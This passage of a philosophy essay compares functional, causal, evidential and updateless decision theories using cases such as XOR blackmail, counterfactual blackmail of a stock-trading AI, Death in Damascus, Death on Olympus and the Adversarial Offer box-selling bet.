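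Followers of FDT can't use this reply as freely as causalists do, because they want the one-boxers' winnings in Newcomb's problem to count in their favour. They need a way to distinguish problems that reveal a flaw in a theory from those that merely penalise people for following a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second kind with "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor gave money to people who followed this rule and punished everyone else, the rule's followers would get rich, but nobody would think that made it a better rule.

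They count a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. By this test, a problem is unfair if a predictor scans people's brains and fines those who follow CDT, or pays people now for what they would do in some other problem. Newcomb's problem is fair, because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reason.

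The letter passes this test too. The homeowner understands the scheme, and the sender's rule depends only on whether she has termites and whether she would pay. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse for different reasons, but the sender treats them identically. An agent who picks whichever option comes first alphabetically would choose "pay" over "refuse", and the sender would treat her just like a follower of EDT. Being disposed to refuse also doesn't make termites more likely.

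This verdict holds only if "behaviour" includes what someone would do in a situation that never arises. The 900 refusers with sound houses never get a letter because they would have refused to pay. A critic who thinks only actual choices should count could object, but the same objection would apply to any story in which a predictor acts before the agent does.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a follower of FDT and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, but a follower of FDT always loses, while others may not. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair, but they have no general method for turning it into an equivalent problem for a different theory. The lack of a definition matters less for the letter, because the sender's rule doesn't refer to any particular agent or theory.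 Passing the fairness test means only that the extra $900 payers lose on average results from their behaviour, not from a penalty on their theory. It doesn't settle whether average losses are the right measure of a rational choice.

### What the sender can charge

The sender is greedy and gets nothing from refusers. Since investigating a house and predicting its owner must cost something, the scheme is never worth running on a known refuser. A known payer hands over $900 on average when the demand is $1,000, so the scheme is worth running on her if it costs less than that. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a competent predictor who knows that someone follows EDT can reliably extract money from her by showing her carefully constructed good news. A sender could return with rumours about the roof, the wiring and the drains. Over ten such schemes, each about a different 10% risk, a payer would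 hand over $9,000 on average. Followers of CDT are safe from these schemes, although a different kind of blackmail does extract money from them.

The sender could also demand far more than $1,000. An evidential agent who trusts the predictor completely will pay any sum below $1,000,000, since she expects to lose that much if she refuses. The sender could collect $899.1 million from the 900 households without termites by demanding $999,000 from each, about nine times the damage that termites do to the whole town.

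In Soares and Fallenstein's original stock-trading version, the researcher demands $100 million over a 0.4% chance of a $150 million scandal. This is closer to what a greedy sender would do. If the agent would pay, the researcher sends a message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time.

Expected cost of paying = 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million

Expected cost of refusing = 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

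The agent that pays loses 167 times as much on average, although the scandal is equally likely either way. The two versions have the same structure, but the losses differ greatly in size.

| | Termites | Stock trading |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of being a payer, counting everyone | $900 | $99.6 million |
| Extra loss of refusers, counting only those who get a message | $999,000 | $50 million |

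In the termite version, the count that favours paying has a much larger difference than the count that favours refusing, which may be why some readers feel tempted to pay. In the trading version, the count that favours refusing has the larger difference. The reasons for each answer are the same in both versions, so someone whose answer changes between them is probably responding to the amounts of money.

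While the scheme is running, a refuser learns for free whether her house has termites, because she gets a letter if and only if it does. A payer gets the letter only if her house is sound, and she then pays $1,000. Her only sign of termites is that no letter comes, which she could easily miss or attribute to the sender losing interest. Refusers can't count on this free information for long, however, because a sender who expects no money from them has no reason to inspect their houses.

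### What an evidential agent would pay to be bound

The homeowner can see much of this herself by considering the scheme before any letter could arrive. Suppose she follows EDT and someone offers her a contract that makes it impossible for her to pay the sender. Signing lowers her expected loss from $100,900 to $100,000, because without the contract she expects to pay whenever a letter comes. Signing is no evidence about termites, so she would pay up to $900 for the contract. In the stock-trading version, the agent would pay up to $99.6 million.

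She would sign even if the predictor had already made the prediction, as long as she didn't know whether a letter was coming. An infallible predictor would have foreseen her signature, so by her reasoning signing is still evidence that she will get a letter only if she has termites. Alternatively, she could pay a neighbour up to $900 to throw away her mail unread, since someone who never sees the demand never pays it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that one advantage of FDT is that its followers do not pay to avoid information.

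When the letter arrives, her valuation of the contract reverses. If it has an exit clause, she will now give up to $999,000 to use it, because her house is sound whenever she gets out and pays. The predictor will have foreseen that too, so the contract protects her only if she cannot get out of it.

The homeowner foresaw the letter, knew exactly how she would respond to it, and was willing to pay to prevent that response. Her preferences over outcomes haven't changed. These facts count against an evidentialist's reply that she only changed her mind on learning something new. Soares and Fallenstein use the term *optimization target* for an agent's preferences together with her method of imagining the alternatives. They show in detail how a causal agent's target drifts over time, which makes the agent want to bind its later self, and they note that EDT has a similar instability.

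Yudkowsky and Soares use offers of commitment to find out which correlations an agent can exploit. Before Newcomb's predictor makes a prediction, a causal agent would accept a contract to take only the opaque box, since signing it would cause the predictor to fill that box. She would reject a contract not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because signing wouldn't improve her health. In XOR blackmail, the test counts against EDT alone, because followers of CDT and FDT would refuse the blackmailer anyway and so would pay nothing for a contract to refuse. But someone who favours CDT can't treat a willingness to buy commitments as decisive against a theory, because a causal agent would pay a lot for one in Newcomb's problem.

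### Letting the theories compete

If outcomes matter, one could compare decision theories by letting their followers multiply according to how well they do. Topper (2020) ran a computer simulation of this in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. Agents play a game many times. Higher scorers are more likely to reproduce, lower scorers are more likely to die, and a few agents change type at random. Topper hoped to answer critics who ask what sense it makes to reduce the chance of a bad situation once you are already in it. If agents who behave that way spread, their behavior gives them a real advantage.

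Topper's first game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The 10,000 players were a mixture of FDT agents, agents who always cooperate, and agents who always defect, as a CDT agent would. Each player saw a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation their expected score was 6.8 points a round, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and they went on to take over the population. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents.

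The second game was a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor put the larger prize in its box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the smaller prize behind on seeing both boxes full. With prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time, FDT agents averaged 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT spread quickly. When Topper chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of the first six runs. In the third game, players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess, and the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper concedes that the CDT agents in this game used a rather shallow rule, since they didn't try to predict one another.

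None of these games involves the letter, and Topper left EDT out because of its "problems and unpopularity", so the results are not direct evidence about paying the sender. The method matches one side of the dispute over whom to count, because a type's success depends on all its members, including payers who have termites and get no letter. If someone added the letter to the simulation, refusers should slowly outgrow payers. The advantage would be slight with termites. If every household started with $2 million, refusers would end up about 0.05% richer on average. The advantage would be enormous in the stock-trading version.

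Even then, the simulation would favour FDT only over EDT. Followers of CDT also refuse to pay, lose the same $100,000 on average, and would multiply just as fast. Followers of FDT can multiply faster than followers of CDT only in problems where the two theories recommend different acts.

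## Checking the causal theory on cases where it loses

The letter gives no reason to prefer FDT to standard CDT, because followers of both theories keep their $1,000. To argue against CDT, supporters of FDT need problems in which an agent who follows CDT ends up worse off. Some of their examples involve a blackmailer with a real threat, and in the others a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice, usually to her disadvantage.

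### A threat the sender can carry out

Soares and Fallenstein call their example counterfactual blackmail. A researcher has the source code of a wealthy stock-trading AI and can predict its actions perfectly. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the AI will pay.

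Suppose the researcher has released the virus. A causal agent compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. An evidential agent also pays, because refusing is now certain evidence of the larger loss. The researcher can foresee that either agent will pay, and so releases the virus. A functional agent considers what would happen if its decision function returned "refuse" on finding the virus released. The researcher would have foreseen the refusal and not released the virus, so the agent would have lost nothing, whereas returning "pay" would cost it $100 million. The functional agent therefore refuses, and the researcher does not blackmail it.

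| | The letter | The virus |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large loss comes from | Termites that were there already | The researcher's own virus |
| When the demand comes | If exactly one of termites and predicted payment holds | If the researcher predicts payment |
| What paying does once the demand has come | Nothing useful | Prevents a $150 million loss |
| What being a refuser does | Changes who gets a letter | Keeps the virus from being released |
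| EDT | Pay | Pay |
| CDT | Refuse | Pay |
| FDT | Refuse | Refuse |

In both cases, the causal agent holds fixed whatever its act can't affect. In the letter case that includes the termites, so paying is a waste. In the virus case it includes the release of the virus but not the crash, so paying saves $50 million.

A homeowner who refuses to pay after getting the letter saves $1,000 whether or not she has termites, but an agent that refuses after the virus is out loses an extra $50 million. A refuser never suffers this loss with a perfect predictor but sometimes will with a fallible one, so the functional agent has to consider how often the blackmailer makes mistakes.

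Yudkowsky and Soares do this calculation for a similar case, in which a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying always costs $1,000, so the functional agent refuses. They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This must be a slip for 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100 on average. In the virus case, the demand is so large compared with the threatened damage that she would refuse even if the blackmailer wrongly threatened three refusers in five.

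A causalist can point out that a causal agent would bind itself to refuse before the researcher got its code, since doing so would cause the researcher to leave it alone. Soares and Fallenstein agree, but reply with a variant called retro blackmail, in which the researcher already has the agent's original code and the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The agent would do well to rewrite itself to refuse, because anyone reading the original code could predict the rewrite. But a causal agent treats the researcher's prediction as beyond its influence. If it expects the researcher to release the virus anyway, it wants to remain able to pay, and it might spend up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

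### When the threat has already arrived

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT gives insane advice about blackmail. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well, though not infallibly, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. A follower of FDT refuses because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

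Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent who follows functional decision theory refuses blackmail even after receiving the threat, and even when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. She does so because refusing loses her the least on average across all the situations her decision function might face. They admit that this is an odd conclusion to apply in real life.

A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the objection fails whether or not the blackmailer is infallible, because an infallible blackmailer never threatens a refuser and a fallible one threatens her so rarely that refusing is still better on average. Schwarz replied that average success across a population is the wrong test, and that it is better to ask which theory gives good results in a decision problem, however the agent came to be in it. He conceded that he could not prove this, as he had earlier conceded that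 neither side could prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

The example is less damaging than it first appears because the blackmailer demands only $1. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, then an FDT agent pays unless the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Schwarz can still stipulate a blackmailer that accurate, and then an FDT agent who is threatened by mistake does accept ruin to save $1.

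Schwarz also suggests getting the benefits of refusing by changing what the agent wants. A causal agent with enough pride would rather see both herself and the blackmailer ruined than submit, so she refuses, and blackmailers avoid her. *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to Schwarz and other critics, compares this to fixing a bad chess program by defining the opening position as a win. The comparison is a little unfair, since Schwarz is discussing how to design a successful agent, and giving it different goals is one way to do that. But the proposal doesn't change CDT's advice to an agent without pride, who still attracts blackmailers.

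Blackmail therefore divides people much as Newcomb's problem does. *Cheating Death in Damascus* relies instead on problems where an agent who follows causal decision theory regrets her choice almost as soon as she makes it.

### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the story into decision theory in 1978. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, you are in Damascus when Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay where you are or spend $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death will kill you if he goes to the city you choose. Otherwise you survive, which is worth $1,000 to you. Death decided yesterday where to go, based on a perfect prediction of your choice, and he can't change his mind.

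Your choice has no causal effect on where Death goes, but it is excellent evidence about it. If *p* is your probability that you will stay, it is also your probability that Death will be in Damascus, and a causal agent calculates

U(stay) = $1,000 × (1 − *p*)

U(flee) = $1,000 × *p* − $1

| Chance you give to staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $999 |
| 90% | $100 | $899 |
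| 50.05% | $499.50 | $499.50 |
| 0% | $1,000 | −$1 |

Whichever city you expect to be in, the other one looks better. James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, has proposed a way out that draws on Brian Skyrms's work on deliberation. Suppose you start out 90% sure that you will stay. Fleeing then looks better, and since you think of yourself as someone who does what looks best, you become a little more confident that you will flee. That is also evidence that Death will be in Aleppo, so you recalculate both values and adjust again. You stop when recalculating no longer changes your confidence, which happens when you give staying a 50.05% chance and fleeing 49.95%. According to Joyce, you may then do either.

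*Cheating Death in Damascus* lets the causal agent decide by flipping a mental coin weighted to match these probabilities. Death can predict how the coin will land but she can't, so she pays $1 to flee almost half the time and dies every time. A functional agent considers each possible output of her decision function together with Death's matching prediction. She sees that she dies in either city, so she stays and saves the dollar. An evidential agent also stays.

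A wasted dollar is a weak objection to CDT, though, and Joyce's view permits the causal agent to stay as well as to flee. Causalists can also say that a feeling of instability is appropriate, because whichever city she chooses will be the wrong one. But the case reveals a mismatch that can cost her more. She is certain that she will die, yet at her point of balance she values both options as if she had about an even chance of living.

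### A coin that Death cannot predict

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, found a way to exploit the mismatch. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a version in which fleeing is now free, but someone offers to sell you a truly random coin for $1, which you can use to decide where to go. Death can foresee whether you will buy the coin but not how it will land. He will be waiting for you if you don't buy it, but you have an even chance of survival if you do.

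U(coin) = 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499

The causal agent values staying at $1,000 × (1 − *p*) and fleeing at $1,000 × *p*, where *p* is her probability that Death is in Damascus. These values add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is always $500 or more. Whatever she believes about where Death is, she therefore turns down the coin and dies. Functional and evidential agents would pay up to $500 for the coin.

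*Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes in a note that this result counts only against the version of CDT that Joyce and Frank Arntzenius develop, and that another version might recommend the coin. Schwarz explores this possibility in the blog post *Dicing with death*. When a causal agent's deliberation ends in a tie, something other than her reasons has to break it, and to her, this works like a coin toss. How well she does depends on whether Death can foresee the outcome. Schwarz's comparison, in dollars, is as follows.

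| What Death can foresee | Average for CDT | Average for EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | $500 | $499 |
| The coin but not the tie-break | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break but not the coin | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

Ahmed's argument needs the third row. Schwarz argues that even there a causal agent shouldn't stay undecided. She knows that Death will foresee how she breaks the tie, so staying undecided means certain death, and all three of her options look better. But none of the options is stable either. As soon as she leans towards one city, the other looks better. If she is sure she will buy the coin, going straight to a city looks a dollar better, since Death can't have foreseen where the coin would send her. Schwarz concludes that CDT may permit nothing here, which he calls "a little awkward", and suggests adding a rule to choose among unstable states, of which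 buying the coin ranks highest.

He also questions whether buying the coin is obviously right. Suppose the price is your arms instead of $1. If you are confident that you will pay, Death has had to guess where you will be, so you could walk to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep both arms. This makes the coin look less attractive, but someone who acts on that reasoning doesn't use the coin, and Death will have foreseen that.

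Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts Ahmed's arithmetic but doubts that the story makes sense. At the point of balance, you have no reason to choose one city over the other and don't know which you will choose. It is unclear how Death could know either, if he can't predict a coin. Statistics about your past wouldn't help him, because you have never been in this situation. Simulating your reasoning would show him only that you reach a tie. And if you can break ties unpredictably in your head, you don't need to buy a coin.

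It's fair to ask for more detail here, but the story isn't contradictory. A choice can be unpredictable to the person making it and predictable to someone who knows more about her brain. If the tie-break is an ordinary physical process and the coin is truly random, Death could foresee the tie-break but not the coin flip.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. You have a gadget that randomises the direction of your kick but leaves a small scar on your hand. If the keeper reads your movements as you kick, you should use it. If he decides where to dive when you step onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks you shouldn't use it, and he likens Death to this second keeper. But if a keeper saves 99% of ordinary shots with his eyes closed, a player who believes that has a 1% chance of scoring without the gadget and a 50% chance with it. Only someone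 who already agrees with CDT is likely to share Lu's intuition. Lu admits that causal agents do badly if the story is coherent and they can't randomise for themselves, but blames this on the situation Death has put them in.

### Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares designed another case as a counterexample to every standard version of CDT. You can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo, both for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is again worth $1,000. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk with the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501. After subtracting the fee, you gain $500 if you die there and lose $1 if you survive.

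| You go to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

In every column, Olympus is worse than either city. A causal agent can't affect which column she is in, so she never climbs, and no theory about how she should deliberate or break ties can change that. But Death always goes where she goes, so only the outcomes on the diagonal ever occur. She gets $0 in either city, while functional and evidential agents climb Olympus and get $500. *Cheating Death in Damascus* mentions one possible exception among causal theories, Wolfgang Spohn's, but it is far from standard and also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

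A causalist can give the same answer here as in Newcomb's problem. If Death is on Olympus, someone who climbs it gets $500 when she could have had $1,000 in either city. Anyone who finds dominance reasoning convincing in Newcomb's problem has no obvious reason to give it up in this case, so the case may persuade few people who weren't already persuaded.

But one of the usual defences of taking both boxes does not carry over. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can say that she made the best of a bad situation, since taking only that box would have left her with nothing. A causal agent who meets Death in Damascus can't, because by her own way of judging what would have happened, going to Aleppo would have earned her $1,000. Both she and the climber have something to regret, but the climber also has $500.

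### Selling boxes to a causal agent

In all of these cases, Death or a blackmailer forces the agent into an unpleasant situation. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a bet that a causal agent is free to decline, and shows that she takes it and loses money on average.

In a bet called Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so a box the buyer chooses has only a 25% chance of containing the money.

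Average result of buying = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Evidential and functional agents don't buy a box. A causal agent reasons that the contents are already settled. The seller can't have predicted that she would buy both boxes, so at least one must contain $3. Whatever she believes about the prediction, she must then give at least one box a 50% or higher chance of containing the money. She values that box at $1.50 or more, so she buys it for $1. If 100 causal agents each buy a box, they pay $100 and find about $75.

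Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice that turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that if she refuses, she will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays the $0.20. She could have kept all her money by refusing both offers.

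The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict a causalist well enough. A seller who is right 55% of the time can fill a box with $2.10 instead of $3. A box that looks 50% likely to be full then seems worth $1.05, but the one the buyer chooses is worth about $0.95. People are often more predictable than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code could predict it perfectly.

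A buyer with a truly random coin could do better by using it to choose a box, since one of the two would still be full. Standard CDT doesn't require her to use the coin, because she never strictly prefers it to picking a box herself. The seller can also guard against the coin by watching the buyer and emptying both boxes if the buyer tosses it. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a causal agent picks a box without it, as before.

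Another reply is that sequences of choices often make sensible people look inconsistent. Before Newcomb's predictor examines her, a causal agent would bind herself to take one box, but if she first chose afterwards, she would take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this example, because she loses her causal influence over the prediction between those two times. In their case, the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. The original bet also involves only one choice, so this reply doesn't apply to it.

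A causalist can also repeat Weatherson's warning about cases built to favour one theory. Part of the answer is that such cases usually just give the favoured theory's followers more money, without making anyone else give up money they were free to keep. But the letter does get evidential agents to pay voluntarily, so although the boxes show a fault in CDT, they don't show that EDT has none.

### Changing CDT to avoid the loss

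Requiring the buyer to choose a ratifiable option does not help, because there isn't one. If she is sure she will buy the first box, the second looks better. If she is sure she will decline, both boxes probably contain $3 each, so buying one looks better. Following the plan that was best on Monday according to CDT would stop her paying to cancel the sale, but she would still buy a box in the one-day version.

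Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider letting her use several probability distributions at once. The first box is probably empty on one of them, and the second is probably empty on another. If she judges each option by the distribution that makes it look worst, she buys neither box. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better on every distribution.

Another proposal is that she should be averse to risk. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) applies this proposal to a similar case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An agent can take an envelope containing $40, or one of two boxes, A and B. If a reliable predictor expected her to take A, he has put $100 in B, and if he expected her to take B, he has put $100 in A. If he expected her to take the envelope, he has put $50 in each box. An ordinary causal agent never takes the envelope,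 because the boxes always hold $100 between them and so she must value at least one of them at $50 or more.

Solomon uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which a cautious agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. The agent in Solomon's example squares that chance. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected her to take the envelope and a 25% chance for each box, either box has a 75% chance of holding at least $50 and a 25% chance of holding $100.

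Value of a box = 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25

She now prefers the $40 envelope. A causalist who thinks such caution is irrational can say instead that this is why the envelope tempts people, and that they should resist it.

The same weighting sometimes keeps the buyer in Adversarial Offer from losing money. If she thinks a box is 50% likely to be full, buying it is worth 0.5² × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 to her, and she declines. But if she becomes confident that she will decline, she has reason to think the seller foresaw it and filled both boxes. Once she thinks a box is more than about 58% likely to be full, she again wants to buy it. The proposal with several distributions has a similar problem, since someone who knows she always declines has little reason to keep a distribution on which a given box is probably empty.

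Solomon accepts that caution doesn't resolve every unstable case. For example, a causal agent who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city won't buy Ahmed's coin, however much she dislikes risk, because choosing a city herself gives her the same chance of survival and costs a dollar less.

### Which cases hold up best

Adversarial Offer is the hardest of these cases for standard CDT. The seller has an obvious motive and needs no supernatural powers, and the buyer could decline without losing any money. A causalist can correctly reply that a friend who had looked inside the boxes would always tell the buyer to buy one. But without such a friend, she has to choose the box herself, and the box she chooses is usually empty.

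Death on Olympus applies to more versions of CDT than the coin and box cases do, because no theory that forbids dominated acts allows the climb. A revised causal theory could allow buying the coin and declining the boxes, since neither act is worse than a particular alternative in every state. No such revision would allow the climb, but to accept the climb, causalists would have to give up the dominance principle they rely on in Newcomb's problem. Death in Damascus is best read as preparation for the other two cases about Death, since the agent loses only a dollar in it and Joyce permits the agent to avoid that loss.

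Blackmail is the most disputed case and the only one here in which FDT does better than both of its rivals. Like a functional agent, an evidential agent stays in Damascus, buys the coin, climbs Olympus and leaves the seller's boxes alone. An argument for FDT that doesn't rely on blackmail therefore needs at least two problems, such as the letter against EDT and Adversarial Offer against CDT.

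## Checking whether other theories do as well

FDT differs from EDT in two ways. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function, whereas an EDT agent conditions on her act. The FDT agent also weighs her options without first conditioning on the letter. Either difference might explain why she refuses to pay, and a philosopher could accept one and reject the other.

### Six theories from two choices

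An agent can evaluate an option by conditioning on it, by intervening on the act, or by intervening on the output of her decision function. With each method, she can either update on her observations first or compare policies using her prior. Decision theorists call agents who do the latter *updateless*. Together, these choices give six theories. In the table, an asterisk marks an answer that depends on how one models the case. The table assumes that the agent can't work out what the predictor foresaw.

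| Supposes an option by | Updates first? | Letter | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on it | Yes (EDT) | Pays | One box | Refrains* |
| Conditioning on it | No (updateless EDT) | Refuses | One box | Refrains* |
| Intervening on the act | Yes (CDT) | Refuses | Both boxes | Smokes |
| Intervening on the policy | No (updateless CDT) | Refuses | One or both* | Smokes |
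| Intervening on the decision function | Yes | Pays or refuses* | One box | Smokes |
| Intervening on the decision function | No (FDT) | Refuses | One box | Smokes |

Whether an evidential agent smokes depends on how the lesion makes people smoke. If it works only through a craving, an ordinary EDT agent notices the craving, updates on it and smokes, which is the tickle defence. An updateless agent doesn't update on the craving, but compares policies for what to do if she feels it. She also smokes if people with and without the lesion have the same policies and differ only in whether they get the craving, because her policy is then no evidence about the lesion. If the lesion changes people's policies, both agents refrain.

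Yudkowsky and Soares derive functional decision theory's answer from a model in which the lesion changes what the agent wants. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and −$1 if she doesn't, and she can't tell which. She holds the chance of the lesion, *p*, fixed for both outputs of her decision function, so smoking is better by *p* × $1,000. Causal agents also smoke, whether they choose acts or policies, because neither causes the lesion.

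For updateless CDT, the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on when the agent imagines setting her policy. If she imagines setting it before the predictor examines her, it affects the prediction, and she takes one box. If she imagines setting it afterwards, she takes both. Soares and Fallenstein find the same dependence on timing in their blackmail cases. An updateless causal agent won't pay the researcher to stop the virus in the basic version, but she still pays in retro blackmail, where the researcher already has her original code. In XOR blackmail, her policy can affect how often letters come but not whether she has termites, so paying is a waste whenever she imagines setting it.

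The remaining asterisk belongs to an agent who intervenes on her decision function and also updates on the letter. Her answer depends on which she does first. Suppose she sets the output to "pay" and then takes account of the letter. Given that output, the letter comes only to sound houses, so she expects to lose $1,000. If she sets it to "refuse", the letter comes only to infested houses, and she expects to lose $1,000,000. She pays. Now suppose she updates first, arriving at some probability *p* of termites, and then sets the output and lets the letter vary with it:

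U(pay) = *p* × (−$1,000,000) + (1 − *p*) × (−$1,000)

U(refuse) = *p* × (−$1,000,000)

This time she refuses, unless she is already certain of termites, in which case the two options tie.

Either of two changes to EDT is enough to keep the homeowner from paying. She can intervene on her act while still updating, or she can stop updating while still conditioning. Intervening on the decision function, as FDT does, isn't necessary, and it may not be sufficient for an agent who updates.

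### EDT without the update

An updateless evidential agent asks how good the news would be that she has a given policy, before she takes account of any letter. In the termite case she can lose money only to termites or to the sender, so

V(policy) = −$1,000,000 × P(termites | policy) − $1,000 × P(she pays the sender | policy)

Nothing in the story suggests that people who would pay have sounder houses than people who would refuse. The homeowner's policy is therefore no evidence about termites, and the probability that her house has them is 10% whether she would pay or refuse. If the predictor is infallible, a homeowner who would pay gets a letter exactly when her house is sound, which has a probability of 90%.

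V(pay if a letter comes) = −$100,000 − $900 = −$100,900

V(refuse if a letter comes) = −$100,000 − $0 = −$100,000

She refuses, because the termite losses are the same either way and paying only adds a cost. Her totals match the functional agent's, although she used only ordinary conditional probabilities and no interventions.

Like the two switches of the lamp, whether a person would pay and whether they have termites are correlated only among people who have the letter. Ordinary EDT pays because it conditions on both the letter and the act.

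Choosing a policy before updating also gives EDT the right answer in Isaacs and Levinstein's case of John and his kidnappers. Before any light flashes, John's chance of torture is 50% whether or not his policy is to pay when he sees red. If that is his policy, he sees an average of 1.09 red lights, so it costs him $1.09 on average and gains him nothing. Both cases therefore count against EDT with updating, but not against every evidential theory.

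### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, described a theory of this kind four years before Soares and Fallenstein introduced the letter. Meacham was answering the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had imagined Satan offering Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. The first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. Each piece gives her utility equal to its fraction of the apple, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking any given piece leaves her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes every piece and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused them all.

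Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed this on Eve's inability to bind herself rather than on standard decision theory, because she would do well if she could bind herself to stop after some finite number of pieces. Meacham replies that this only shows she would be fine in a different situation. Some rules also keep an unbound Eve out of trouble, such as doing whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to at the start.

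To apply this rule, which Meacham calls *cohesive decision theory*, an agent considers complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face. She rates a strategy *S* by her initial probabilities and initial utilities:

CoEU(*S*) = Σ P₀(*w*, if *S*) × U₀(*w*)

where *w* ranges over the ways the world might be. Then she performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present problem. Reading "if" as conditioning gives an evidential version, and a causal reading gives a causal one.

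Both versions refuse to pay when the letter arrives. Judged from the start of her life, a strategy of paying neither indicates nor causes a sound house, and it exposes her to the sender's demands. In Newcomb's problem, both take one box if the prediction comes after the starting point. If the predictor made its prediction before she was born, the causal version can't influence it and takes both boxes, while the evidential version still takes one. The causal version matches FDT in every column of the table, and the two can differ only when a prediction comes before the starting point.

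The theory must specify the agent's initial probabilities. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use whatever she happened to believe first, and prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. The choice makes little difference in the letter case, provided those beliefs treat payers and refusers alike. Some also object that an agent should do what seems reasonable on her current beliefs. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility on current beliefs, the objection assumes what is in dispute. That reply is fair, but it doesn't give a homeowner who has received the letter any positive reason to go back to her initial probabilities.

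Refusing to update also has a drawback, because it changes her behaviour in other problems. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Topper simulated, an ordinary EDT agent who sees two full boxes takes both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An updateless one takes only box B, because the predictor fills it only for people it expects to do that. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent takes both boxes whenever box B is empty, that policy has an expected value of $990,010 on the prior, against $11,000 for always taking both. An evidentialist who goes updateless to avoid wasting $1,000 on the letter must therefore also be willing to leave behind $1,000 she can see. Meacham counts this among the theory's counterintuitive results.

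### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post that asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm can read its own source code and receives a string *X* containing all its memories and sensory data. It has to return an output string *Y*. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

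EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

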